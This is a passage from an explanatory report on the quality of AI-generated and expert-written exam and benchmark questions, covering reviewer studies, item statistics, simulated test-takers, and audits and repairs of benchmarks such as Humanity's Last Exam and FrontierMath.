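The rubrics also differed. Pathology teachers scored clarity and accuracy, while the epilepsy reviewers also scored the wrong options, the level of thinking required and the usefulness for teaching. The wrong options were the weakest part, with median scores of 2 or 3 for every model, compared with 4 or 5 for clarity. Claude-5 gave the correct answer key for 59 of its 60 questions, yet 32 needed major revision. A reviewer scoring only clarity and accuracy might have passed many of those 32.

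Prompts and subject matter probably explain some of the rest. The pathology teachers sometimes gave GPT-4 source documents, whereas the epilepsy models had neither documents nor web search. An official revision of seizure classification in 2025 also made outdated terms more likely. Within pathology, teachers kept 60% of the molecular pathology questions unchanged but discarded 42% of the microbiology questions, although different teachers reviewed the two subjects.

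Neither study had its reviewers rate human-written questions, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers were strict or the questions were bad. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues compared machine-written and human-written questions for the IEA, which runs the international school test TIMSS. They had GPT-4o write mathematics and science questions in Polish for fourth-grade pupils and mixed them with real TIMSS questions. Five experienced teachers in each subject rated every question.

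| Share of ratings that called the question ready to use | Real TIMSS questions | Generated questions, by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 46% to 63% |
| Science | 58% | 39% to 51% |

So a third or more of the ratings called for changes to questions that had already been through lengthy development and testing. Any two teachers also gave the same verdict on usefulness for only 55% of the mathematics questions and 45% of the science ones. A low share of "ready to use" verdicts is therefore weak evidence about a generator unless the same people also rate good human-written questions.

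Of the 66 questions that pathology teachers discarded, 28 were too easy, too hard or too esoteric, and 19 had the wrong educational focus. Only 14 had technical problems, such as no correct option. The discarded questions still averaged 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy. LG-Bench's experts also found few errors, but a model had already filtered the questions they reviewed, while the pathology questions had no such filter.

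Factual errors can still be a serious problem with some generators. In the epilepsy study, the share of correct answer keys ranged from 62% for Doubao-2.1 to 98% for Claude-5. Across all seven models, 69 of the 420 keys were wrong.

### Where the hours go

The best record of working time comes from an exam for doctors who want to train in emergency medicine in Hong Kong. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o wrote 100 questions and a panel of 26 experts wrote another 100. Six other specialists reviewed both sets, and everyone logged their time.

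| Person-hours | Generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections | 4 | 5 |
| Final editing | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24.5** | **96** |
| Review as a share of the total | 61% | 18% |

Generating the questions with AI cut the total time by three quarters, and nearly all of the saving came from drafting. Review took almost as long as before, so its share of the work more than tripled. Review, corrections and final editing together made up 82% of the work on the generated set. Halving the review time would save another seven and a half hours, compared with two for making generation instant.

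Fifteen hours for 100 questions is an average of nine minutes per question. If all six specialists read every question, each spent about a minute and a half on it, including meetings. A reviewer can notice a badly worded option in that time but can rarely look up a drug dose.

The time saved also depends on the share of questions kept. In Hong Kong, ChatGPT revised its questions in response to the reviewers' comments until the set was acceptable. A team that instead discarded every question needing major work would have to generate and review more. If the time per generated question stayed the same, the saving would disappear once fewer than about 26% were kept. The epilepsy study's rate of 29% is just above that, and the rate for its weakest model, DeepSeek-V4, was 2%.

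The reviewers also counted the problems in each set of 100:

| Problem | Generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 |
| Irrelevant to emergency medicine | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong level of difficulty | 14 | 1 |
| Same disease as another question | 14 | 7 |
| More than one correct answer, or none | 11 | 1 |
| Logical clue or repeated word that points to the answer | 12 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or unclear wording | 3 | 15 |
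| Implausible wrong options | 3 | 7 |
| Unnecessary information | 5 | 10 |
| Spelling or grammar mistake | 0 | 24 |

Law and colleagues report similar totals for "item writing flaws", 37 in the generated set and 35 in the human-written one, but the types of flaw differed. The human writers' flaws were mostly unclear or padded wording and easily eliminated options, while the generated questions more often lacked a single correct answer or gave it away. This matters for benchmarks because a question with no correct answer, or more than one, makes the score wrong, whereas a spelling mistake rarely does. However, the reviewers knew which questions came from ChatGPT and may have looked for different faults in each set.

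### Item difficulty and discrimination

When people take a test, their answers provide two basic statistics for each item. The difficulty index is the share of people who answer correctly, so a higher number means an easier item. Discrimination measures how well the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Law and colleagues calculated it from the people with the best and worst total scores:

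discrimination = share correct in the top 27% − share correct in the bottom 27%

They treated 0.30 or more as good for a high-stakes exam and anything below 0.20 as poor.

A negative discrimination value is a warning sign because it means the weaker test-takers did better on the question. Suppose 100 students answer a question whose key is wrong. Only three of the 27 strongest students choose the keyed option, because the others know the correct answer, while eight of the 27 weakest choose it. Discrimination is 3/27 − 8/27, or −0.19.

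These statistics depend on who takes the test, since an easy question for doctors may be hard for students. Item response theory tries to separate the question from the people by estimating both at once. In its two-parameter form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is a person's ability (0 is average), β is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination. A person whose ability equals β has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The larger α is, the more steeply that chance rises with ability around this point. A higher β means a harder item, unlike the difficulty index, where a higher value means an easier one.

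### Trials with test-takers

Four studies compared the statistics of generated and human-written items:

| Trial | Test-takers | Screening of the generated items | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 24 doctors | Expert review and revision | Easier | No clear difference |
| Medical imaging | 82 students, 46 doctors | Experts replaced unsuitable items | No clear difference | No clear difference |
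| US college courses | 1,686 students | AI judge | Easier | No clear difference |
| Fourth-grade maths and science | 1,201 pupils | Removal of obvious errors and duplicates; teachers' ratings for a third of items | More items far too easy or too hard | More items with low or negative values |

The Hong Kong doctors took the generated questions as a mock exam and the human-written ones three weeks later as the real exam. They answered 78% of the generated questions correctly and 69% of the human-written ones. Three more weeks of study and higher stakes should have raised their scores on the real exam, so the true difference in difficulty was probably larger. Average discrimination was 0.22 for the generated questions and 0.26 for the human-written ones. With 24 candidates, the top and bottom groups had only six or seven people each, so a single answer could change a question's discrimination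 by about 0.15.

*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 expert-written questions with 24 from GPT-4o on the same topics in radiology, nuclear medicine and radiation oncology. Participants answered all 48 in a single sitting without knowing which were which. They got 67% of the generated questions and 65% of the expert-written ones right. Discrimination was 0.29 for the generated questions and 0.27 for the expert-written ones. Participants guessed a question's source correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance.

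This shows that generated questions can work well in a mock exam after expert screening. GPT-4o produced two candidate questions for each topic, and the team used the second if the first was unsatisfactory. For two topics, both candidates were unsuitable and the team had to prompt again. The study had too few questions to prove that the two sets were equally difficult. Based on a calculation from the published averages, the generated questions could have been anywhere from 10 percentage points harder to 15 points easier, a range that includes the nine-point gap in Hong Kong.

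*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, by Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, reports the largest trial, which covered 91 college classes in the United States. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote questions for 71 of the classes from each instructor's own materials. The same model then discarded questions whose answers it rejected and kept the ten it rated hardest for each class's test. The other 20 classes, all in statistics, took questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement, a standardised test for US high-school students. All the students had taken the same test at the start of the term, which let the researchers put both groups on one scale of ability.

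Students answered 60% of the generated questions correctly and 39% of the Advanced Placement questions. The generated questions had an average difficulty of −0.45 and an average discrimination of 1.3, compared with 0.35 and 1.2 for the Advanced Placement questions. By the formula above, a student of average ability has about a 64% chance of answering a typical generated question correctly and a 40% chance for a typical Advanced Placement question. Isley and colleagues conclude that the generated questions performed comparably to those written by experts.

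That is a reasonable conclusion about the average question, although the researchers did not assign tests at random and most of the generated tests covered other subjects. The study is weaker evidence that few individual questions were flawed. Each class that took a generated test had about 17 students on average, so most generated questions had few responses. With so little data, the statistical model pulls each question's estimate towards the average. It also allows only positive discrimination values, so a question with a wrong answer key would get a mediocre value instead of a negative one. None of the generated questions fell into the study's lowest band for discrimination, but this method could easily hide a few bad ones.

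The Polish trial was better suited to finding them because about 300 pupils answered each question and the statistical model allowed negative values. Muszyński and colleagues tested 96 generated questions and 96 from TIMSS. They had to exclude one of each from the analysis, the generated one because no pupil answered it correctly.

| Problem in the pupils' answers | Generated (96) | TIMSS (95) |
|---|---|---|
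| Far too easy or too hard | 32 | 5 |
| Low discrimination | 11 | 6 |
| Negative discrimination | 4 | 0 |
| A wrong option that almost nobody chose | 16 | 23 |
| At least one problem of any kind | 55 | 37 |

TIMSS questions had more wrong options that fewer than 5% of pupils chose, which makes a question less efficient but doesn't make its answer wrong. Difficulty matters less for a benchmark, which tests AI models rather than ten-year-olds. Negative discrimination is more relevant, because a wrong answer key can cause it in any group that includes people who know the right answer.

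### What teachers missed and pupils revealed

A third of the generated questions in the Polish trial were ones that the teachers had rated highly for usefulness, correctness and difficulty. The other two thirds came from two newer prompts, from which the researchers took the first questions that met basic standards.

| Source of the generated questions | Questions | With at least one problem | With negative discrimination |
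|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for high teacher ratings | 32 | 18 | 3 |
| Simple prompt | 32 | 18 | 1 |
| Prompt asking for harder questions | 32 | 19 | 0 |

The teachers' approval made no visible difference to the number of problems. They had approved three of the four questions with negative discrimination. That could be chance with numbers this small, and an estimate slightly below zero doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. The teachers had also chosen from an earlier batch of questions, which may have been worse to begin with.

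Muszyński and colleagues credit the teachers with judging the difficulty of science questions well. Only three of the 16 science questions the teachers approved were far too easy or too hard, compared with eight and seven in the other two sets. But some of this apparent skill may come from the mix of question formats. Nine of the 13 science questions that were too hard required a written answer, and the approved set had only two such questions, while the other sets had seven each. In mathematics, where the formats were more evenly matched, the approved set was no better.

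Pupils' answers also showed overlap between questions. Two questions were about the area of a rectangle measuring 8 by 5 centimetres, and pupils who got one right were more likely to get the other right than their general ability would predict. Someone who rates questions one at a time can easily approve both, although the second adds little information.

Expert reading finds other faults that test-takers' answers can't reveal. A question that is irrelevant to emergency medicine can still separate strong doctors from weak ones, so its statistics may look excellent. A question with an outdated key can do the same if the best students have learned the outdated rule. One pathology teacher discarded a question because newer guidelines had changed the recommended practice. Answers from a class taught the old guidelines would not have revealed the problem. A trial can show an odd pattern of answers,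 but someone has to read the question to find out whether the key, the wording or the teaching is at fault.

Some faults are obvious to any attentive reader. One generated question from the Polish study stated that 84 is divisible by 4 and asked for the largest number that pupils could add to it and still get a multiple of 4, although no largest number exists. When the researchers gave the question back to the model, it answered "4" and rated the question suitable for fifth- or sixth-graders. A screening model that checks whether a question has an answer could make the same mistake and approve this one.

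Experts disagree too much for a single rating to settle an item's quality. Linde and colleagues had four experts rate 24 items for suitability and teaching quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.18 for suitability and 0.07 for teaching quality. This coefficient is near 1 if ratings differ mostly because the items do, and near 0 if they differ because of the raters or chance. The two epilepsy reviewers, who had practised together on pilot questions and had a detailed handbook, reached 0.84 on overall usability. That figure is for the average of their ratings, and averaging raises the coefficient somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

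For an exam, it is therefore sensible to have experts read the questions, then try them on students, then have experts reread any with strange statistics. Benchmark builders rarely have hundreds of qualified people to take their test. They can instead compute the same statistics from AI models' answers, though different models often make the same mistakes.

### Can models stand in for human test-takers?

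Another option is to have a model answer as many different people. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, tested this with a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults had rated how well they could do 14 digital tasks, such as sending a file or scanning for malware, from 1 (not at all) to 4. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b descriptions of 1,300 fictional people, matched to the population by age, education, region and sex, and had it answer as each of them.

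They compared the two sets of answers with a Rasch model, a form of item response theory in which every item has the same discrimination. They estimated item difficulty from the human answers, then placed the simulated people on the same scale.

| | Humans | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating, computer tasks | 21.5% of answers | 0.2% |
| Lowest rating, mobile tasks | 13.7% of answers | 0.3% |
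| Lowest rating on every computer task | 14.2% of people | None |
| Lowest rating on every mobile task | 6.5% of people | None |

The simulated respondents did not include the people with the weakest skills. Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86% of the real respondents gave themselves the lowest rating on every computer task, but none of the simulated ones did.

The simulated answers were too regular. For 12 of the 14 items, they were more predictable than they would be under the Rasch model. A common quality check, Cronbach's alpha, would not have revealed this. It measures how closely a person's answers to different items go together, and it was about 0.94 for the simulated answers, which most researchers would consider excellent.

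Relying on the simulated answers would have led to bad decisions. The developers would have merged the two lowest ratings, which almost nobody seemed to need. In the human data, that would have given 26% of people the same lowest possible score on the computer tasks. The developers would also have added only harder computer tasks, although the real respondents also needed easier ones. Song and Hong tried changing the instructions, reversing the order of the ratings and adding details about each person's use of technology, but none of these restored the missing low end.

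The simulation was more useful for identifying unusual items. Under the study's stricter limit, both the simulated and the human answers flagged the two malware-scanning items for review. But the simulated answers made malware scanning look far harder than it was for people, with a difficulty three to four times the whole range in the human data.

These were self-ratings rather than questions with right answers, and gpt-oss-120b is no longer a leading model. But Song and Hong cite two earlier studies of ordinary test questions with similar results. On algebra questions, Liu and colleagues found a narrower range of ability among models than among people. Säuberli and colleagues tried 18 models as pilot participants for multiple-choice questions and found their answers overconfident. A model that knows the answer may be bad at making a weak student's mistakes. If so, simulated students would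 be least reliable for judging wrong options, which were the weakest part of the generated epilepsy questions.

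## Audits of published benchmarks

Once a benchmark is public, outsiders can check its questions and answer keys. People wrote most of the questions audited so far, so the audits are evidence about screening and expert review, not about AI generators. They show how many flawed questions get past both stages, which work in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the questions.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

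The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a public set of 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The two organisations offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions, and co-authorship to anyone with a question in the set.

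*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark's questions were selected. The first stage was a difficulty filter, in which contributors tried each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. All the models had to answer a short-answer question incorrectly for it to pass, and all but one had to do so for a multiple-choice question. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts.

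Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their own fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers gave each contributor feedback. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Reviewers did not have to verify the contributor's solution in full, and focused on whether the question met the guidelines. In an earlier version of the paper, they could skip a full check if it would take more than five minutes.

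This combination is risky because a difficulty filter tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, and the experts who reviewed the questions next weren't required to look for those errors. The builders relied on sample audits before release and a public "bug bounty" for error reports afterwards.

### FutureHouse's audit and the builders' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse's agent and a team of specialists reached this figure by comparing each answer, and the question writer's reasoning for it, with published work.

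One question was about how long a single-dose ampoule may be used after opening in a sterile environment. The keyed answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert interpreted the US standard as setting that limit only for vials, so an ampoule had to be used immediately. FutureHouse also noticed that AI research tools often give the one-hour answer, perhaps because of a misleading slide online. An agent working alone could therefore have approved the keyed answer.

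Another question asked what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen eating. The keyed answer was nectar, and the author mentioned several papers that recorded it, but FutureHouse couldn't find any. This objection is weaker than the one about ampoules, because such papers may still exist.

The builders had already run two audits before release, each on 200 questions. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve the questions in full, and organisers, authors and auditors discussed any disagreement until they reached consensus. After the first audit, the builders removed or revised questions with similar problems. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five points either way.

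"Humanity's Last Exam" reports a review, done in response to FutureHouse, of a subset of the benchmark's biology, chemistry and health questions. The review found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

HLE's builders give three reasons for preferring the lower number. One is that a single reviewer can miss an obscure source that confirms the answer, such as a decades-old paper. This is a good reason, and it could apply to the snakefly example. Another is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for independent proof. This is also fair, but only 24% of HLE is multiple-choice.

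Their other reason, that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments and are hard for outsiders to verify, is much less convincing. They promise in the same paper that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and outsiders can't identify a wrong answer if they can't check it.

### How the definition of a flaw moves the number

Physicists have also checked part of HLE. Before using its questions to study model reasoning in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and a short written answer. They found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible.

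The team also dropped 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions. Some were ill-posed or self-contradictory, and others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard. Counting all 11 as flawed raises the flaw rate from 16% to at least 25%.

| What counts as a flaw | Questions | Share |
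|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree with the item after discussion | HLE's public set, estimated from samples | 15.4% |
| Reference answer wrong or unphysical | 99 physics questions | 16% |
| The same, or the question is unusable | 99 physics questions | at least 25% |
| Several experts and the author discuss the objection | Biology, chemistry and health subset | 18% |
| One expert objects | Biology, chemistry and health subset | 25% |
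| Published research contradicts the answer | 321 chemistry and biology questions | 29% |

Further review cleared more than a quarter of the disputed questions, lowering the rate from 25% to 18%. Discussion with the author can keep a good question from being rejected, but it can also pressure a reviewer into dropping a valid objection. The builders don't publish enough about the disputed questions to show how often each happened.

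Under each of these definitions, at least about one in seven HLE questions had a serious problem. A model that answered every sound question correctly and never matched a disputed key would score about 85%. A score well above that could mean that the model had memorised keys, shared the question writers' mistakes or guessed the intended meaning of ambiguous questions.

### Repairing the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check and correct the whole public HLE set. The researchers work for the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen team, which makes language models.

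In the first stage, the researchers checked whether each question was usable as published. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared the results with the answer key. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and approved 668 questions, accepting each only if they had positive grounds for thinking that the question and answer were sound.

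The second stage dealt with flaws that looked repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. A repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. This stage produced 1,143 repaired questions. Another 689 remained uncertain because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, authoritative sources or expertise that the team lacked.

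The other 73% of HLE was not necessarily flawed. "Uncertain" often means only that reviewers could not decide. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so questions in the humanities had little chance of being resolved. Many repairs corrected only the question author's written solution, which does not affect a model's score.

The published scores allow a better estimate of how many questions had flaws that matter. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after repair, both on the full set and on the subset in which they had edited the question or answer. For most models, the score gain on the full set was about 26% of the gain on the edited subset. Since only edited questions should change a score, about 26% of the text-only questions must have been edited. Even this figure includes some trivial repairs.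 In computer science, for example, 95% of the defects in question wording were errors of notation or formatting.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, repaired | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, repaired | Unedited questions (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
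| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the others, using 26% as the edited share. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 7 to 10 points on the full set. In the table, the gains average 9.0 points and range from 7.8 to 11.5. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that the repairs broke a tie.

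### Could model-assisted repair favour models?

Using models to audit a benchmark could bias the corrections in two ways. Experts have a reason to recheck a key when models disagree with it, but they are less likely to notice a wrong key that models agree with. The repairs may also move towards the answers that models give. In Zhai and colleagues' audit, one prompt showed a model the question, the existing key and earlier model answers, and asked for the correct answer. Another asked a model to choose among three candidate repairs or reject them all. Zhai and colleagues stress that these outputs were advisory and that experts made the final decisions. But Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers also made their own final decisions, and still moved sharply towards the labels that a model had suggested.

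The scores are consistent with this worry. Every model did better on the repaired questions than on the unedited ones. Grok, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the unedited ones. The models' scores also span only 9 points on the repaired questions, compared with about 24 on the unedited ones. One would expect this if the new keys tended to match answers that most models share.

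There is an innocent explanation, though. Sound questions had to be hard to get into HLE, but an easy question could get in if its answer key was wrong, and correcting the key leaves an easy question. The unedited group also includes most of the 689 uncertain questions, some of which surely have wrong keys that lower the scores. Both explanations may be partly right, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributes. Specialists who hadn't seen any model's answers could find out by solving a random sample of the repaired questions.

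One published repair shows how hard the judgment can be. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question was what share of proposals the target should be expected to accept if the same model fills both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical answer. That may well be what the question should have asked for, but an engineer who had run this setup might defend the original. Such a repair replaces practical experience with the textbook answer, which a model is also more likely to give.

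There is no sign that the repairs favoured Alibaba's own model. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, slightly less than average.

### Finding flawed items from models' scores

Repairing a whole benchmark takes a lot of expert time. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Stanford University used models' scores to decide which questions experts should read first. They started with a matrix with one row per model and one column per question, marking each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. They had results from 40 to 91 models for each of the nine benchmarks they studied.

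The idea is the same as with exam questions, where weaker students can do better on an item with a wrong key because the stronger ones know the right answer. Suppose 40 strong models and 40 weak ones answer two questions:

| | Strong models marked right | Weak models marked right | Correlation with being strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0.44 |
| Question with a wrong key | 4 of 40 | 12 of 40 | −0.25 |

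The study measures this kind of anomaly with three statistics:

- **Item–total correlation** compares the results on one question with the models' total scores.
- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares the question with every other question in turn. It treats each right or wrong result as the visible side of a continuous ability, estimates how closely the two underlying abilities are related, and averages the results.
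- **The item scalability coefficient** adds up how strongly the question varies together with all the others, and divides the sum by the amount of variation that chance would produce.

All three should be positive for a sound question. The argument starts from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark measures about a model, the results must follow the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same discrimination.

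Greater ability then raises the chance of success on every question. Models that do well on one question should therefore tend to do well on the others, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. A question whose correlations with the others are unusually low or negative doesn't fit this pattern.

For each benchmark, experts read the 50 questions with the most anomalous tetrachoric correlations. They confirmed flaws in up to 42 of the 50 (84%). In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that another team had already revised, the reviewer found 16 more invalid questions. Other flaws arose after the questions were written. In a Thai exam, software that extracted text from images had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. Some MMLU questions lost their correct option when someone cut the choices from five to four.

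The 84% figure measures precision on the most suspicious items, not recall. The researchers tested recall on GSM8K, where earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found flaws quickly at first, then more slowly, and each missed some that the others caught.

The experts also reviewed the questions from most to least suspect, with no ordinary questions mixed in for comparison. *BioEVAL* used a better design, in which 17 experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right, randomly mixed with 20 that every model got right. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the hardest and 5 of the easiest, so a low score was a strong warning sign, but reviewing only low-scoring questions would have missed some that needed work.

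Precision can be much lower when builders have already checked the items. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, the builders used signals from a trial run, including disagreement between two model judges, to pick 462 questions for another expert review before release. The experts corrected 112 of them (24%). *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its detection methods with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, nine of which were flawed. The method that combined deliberately altered questions with a model classifier flagged 11 questions, including only four of the nine flawed ones. That is far better than chance, but nine flawed questions are too few for a reliable estimate.

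### When one number isn't enough

The assumption that a single ability explains all the scores is never exactly true. A benchmark may test mathematics, reading and local knowledge at once. The method can still work, because the correlations stay positive if models that are better at one skill also tend to be better at the others and no skill makes any question harder.

Negative correlations can be misleading when models that are better at one skill are worse at others. For example, small models trained in Thailand might do best on a Thai exam's few questions about local law, while large international models do best on everything else. The legal questions would then correlate negatively with the rest, although nothing is wrong with them. A builder who deleted them without reading them would lose some of the exam's most specialised questions.

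The method can also miss real flaws. If the key is wrong and the strongest models all give the same wrong answer, the question looks excellent. This is a realistic risk, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. If no model matches the key, the scores on that question don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. A benchmark filtered for difficulty may contain many of these unmatched questions, which are the most likely to have wrong keys.

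The statistics also require results from many different models. The Stanford team recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A new benchmark rarely has results from that many, so the method works better for audits after release than for screening before it.

### Models as auditors

The Stanford team also tried having a model review the questions before the experts did. The model received each question, its answer key and several models' answers, then classified the question as valid or invalid and gave a short reason for the expert to check. Stanford AI Lab describes this step as especially useful for catching grading errors, where scoring software rejects a correct answer because of its format. For one question, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

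In a test on the first 100 GSM8K questions, OpenAI's o1 reportedly identified invalid questions with a precision of 98%. About 30 of the questions were invalid, and 28 of those had grading problems. One had a wrong key and one was ambiguous, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether a model can find flaws in the items themselves. The 98% can't be precision in the usual sense, because with only 30 invalid questions to find, wrongly flagging one valid question would lower precision to 97% or less. It may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct.

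In *From Small to Large* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did a harder audit, judging the answer keys of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models had missed, but 60 were questions that all twelve had solved. The auditor wasn't told which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second model reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined all 136 flags and upheld 125.

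The design is careful, but no clinician had yet confirmed the results. On 94 of the questions that every model had missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The flag remained on 59 of these, and on 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models'. For each of those 45, either the models were right and the key was wrong, or the reviewer made the same mistake as the models.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The human review therefore gave no sign that the AI-assisted review had overstated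 the problem, although the second figure may include smaller errors. Even with expert writing and vetting, the benchmark had a higher flaw rate than any of the estimates for HLE.

### What flaws do to scores and rankings

Correcting a benchmark usually raises every model's score and leaves the ranking mostly intact. This happened with HLE, and *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports the same for FrontierMath. In the medical audit, removing the 125 flagged questions raised scores by two to three points and changed the order of only two DeepSeek models, which had been tied.

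A higher score after an audit is weak evidence that the audit was right. The medical auditor mostly looked at questions that models had got wrong, and removing such questions raises scores even if every key was correct. Replacing a key with an answer that many models gave has the same effect. Showing that the corrections are sound requires checking them against a source or a proof.

Correcting a benchmark is most likely to change the rankings when scores are close together. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models compared on GSM8K before the revision and ranked second afterwards. Leading models get nearly all of these problems right, so a model's rank changes if it handles the few dozen bad ones differently from the others. On HLE, the gaps between most models were large enough that correcting the benchmark didn't change their order.

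A benchmark can still be hard after its flaws are corrected. FutureHouse released a vetted set of 149 HLE chemistry and biology questions. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 23% of them correctly and that Grok-4 answered 30%, the highest score among the models tested without extra tools.

### Audits of machine-written benchmarks

Outside audits of model-written benchmarks are rare. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined several Icelandic tests, including IcelandicQA, for which a model generated questions and answers that people then verified and corrected. The auditors found IcelandicQA much better than machine-translated benchmarks, but errors still made some of its questions invalid. This result is encouraging for combining generation with human correction, but it doesn't show how much of the quality came from the model, because nobody audited the questions before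 people corrected them.

The other outside check, from 2024, found wrong keys and other faults in Anthropic's 2022 questions. No one seems to have published an audit of a recent two-stage benchmark on the scale of those for HLE. HLE's flaw rates shouldn't simply be applied to such benchmarks, because its contributors competed for money to write questions that models would fail, which rewards obscure and tricky material. Most generators instead work from a document that supports the answer. An audit of their questions also takes less work, since a reviewer can start by comparing the key with that document. But builders who used a difficulty filter and gave experts a few minutes per question took the same risk as HLE's builders.

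## Controls on the expert stage

Experts approved questions in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath that auditors later found to be flawed. Benchmark builders use many precautions, from entry tests to fines, to make expert review more reliable, but they seldom check whether these work.

### Choosing and testing reviewers

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to see what is wrong with a question. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, therefore screened reviewers with a two-round entry test for their benchmark, KINA, which has 899 questions in 261 narrow subjects. The candidates, who were graduate students and senior people from industry, first took a test of depth in their own discipline and then had one attempt at a simulated item. People wrote KINA's questions, but the same review procedure could be used on machine-written ones.

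People who applied to write questions had to name three leading publications in their field and outline a set of questions that would cover it. An applicant could now get good answers to both from a chatbot. The form also asked how they would react if a reviewer sent a question back for better citations. The first option began "The rules are reasonable and necessary", so this item probably screened out few applicants.

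Jin and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed or whether higher scorers later caught more flaws, so the test's value is an assumption. They mention that another benchmark, SuperGPQA, first took questions from a broader crowd and switched to experts after 63% were rejected. They give no rejection rate for the experts' questions, so the 63% figure doesn't show how much the switch helped.

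A sample of real items with known flaws would make a better entry test, because it measures the skill the job requires. The builder could then check whether reviewers who did well on the test also catch more flaws later.

### Rubrics and practice rounds

Written criteria and practice rounds are meant to stop reviewers from applying different standards, and some evidence suggests that they raise agreement. The two epilepsy reviewers, who had practised together with a detailed handbook, agreed with each other far more than the medical imaging experts did, although the two studies also differed in other ways. But reviewers who practise together can also learn the same mistakes.

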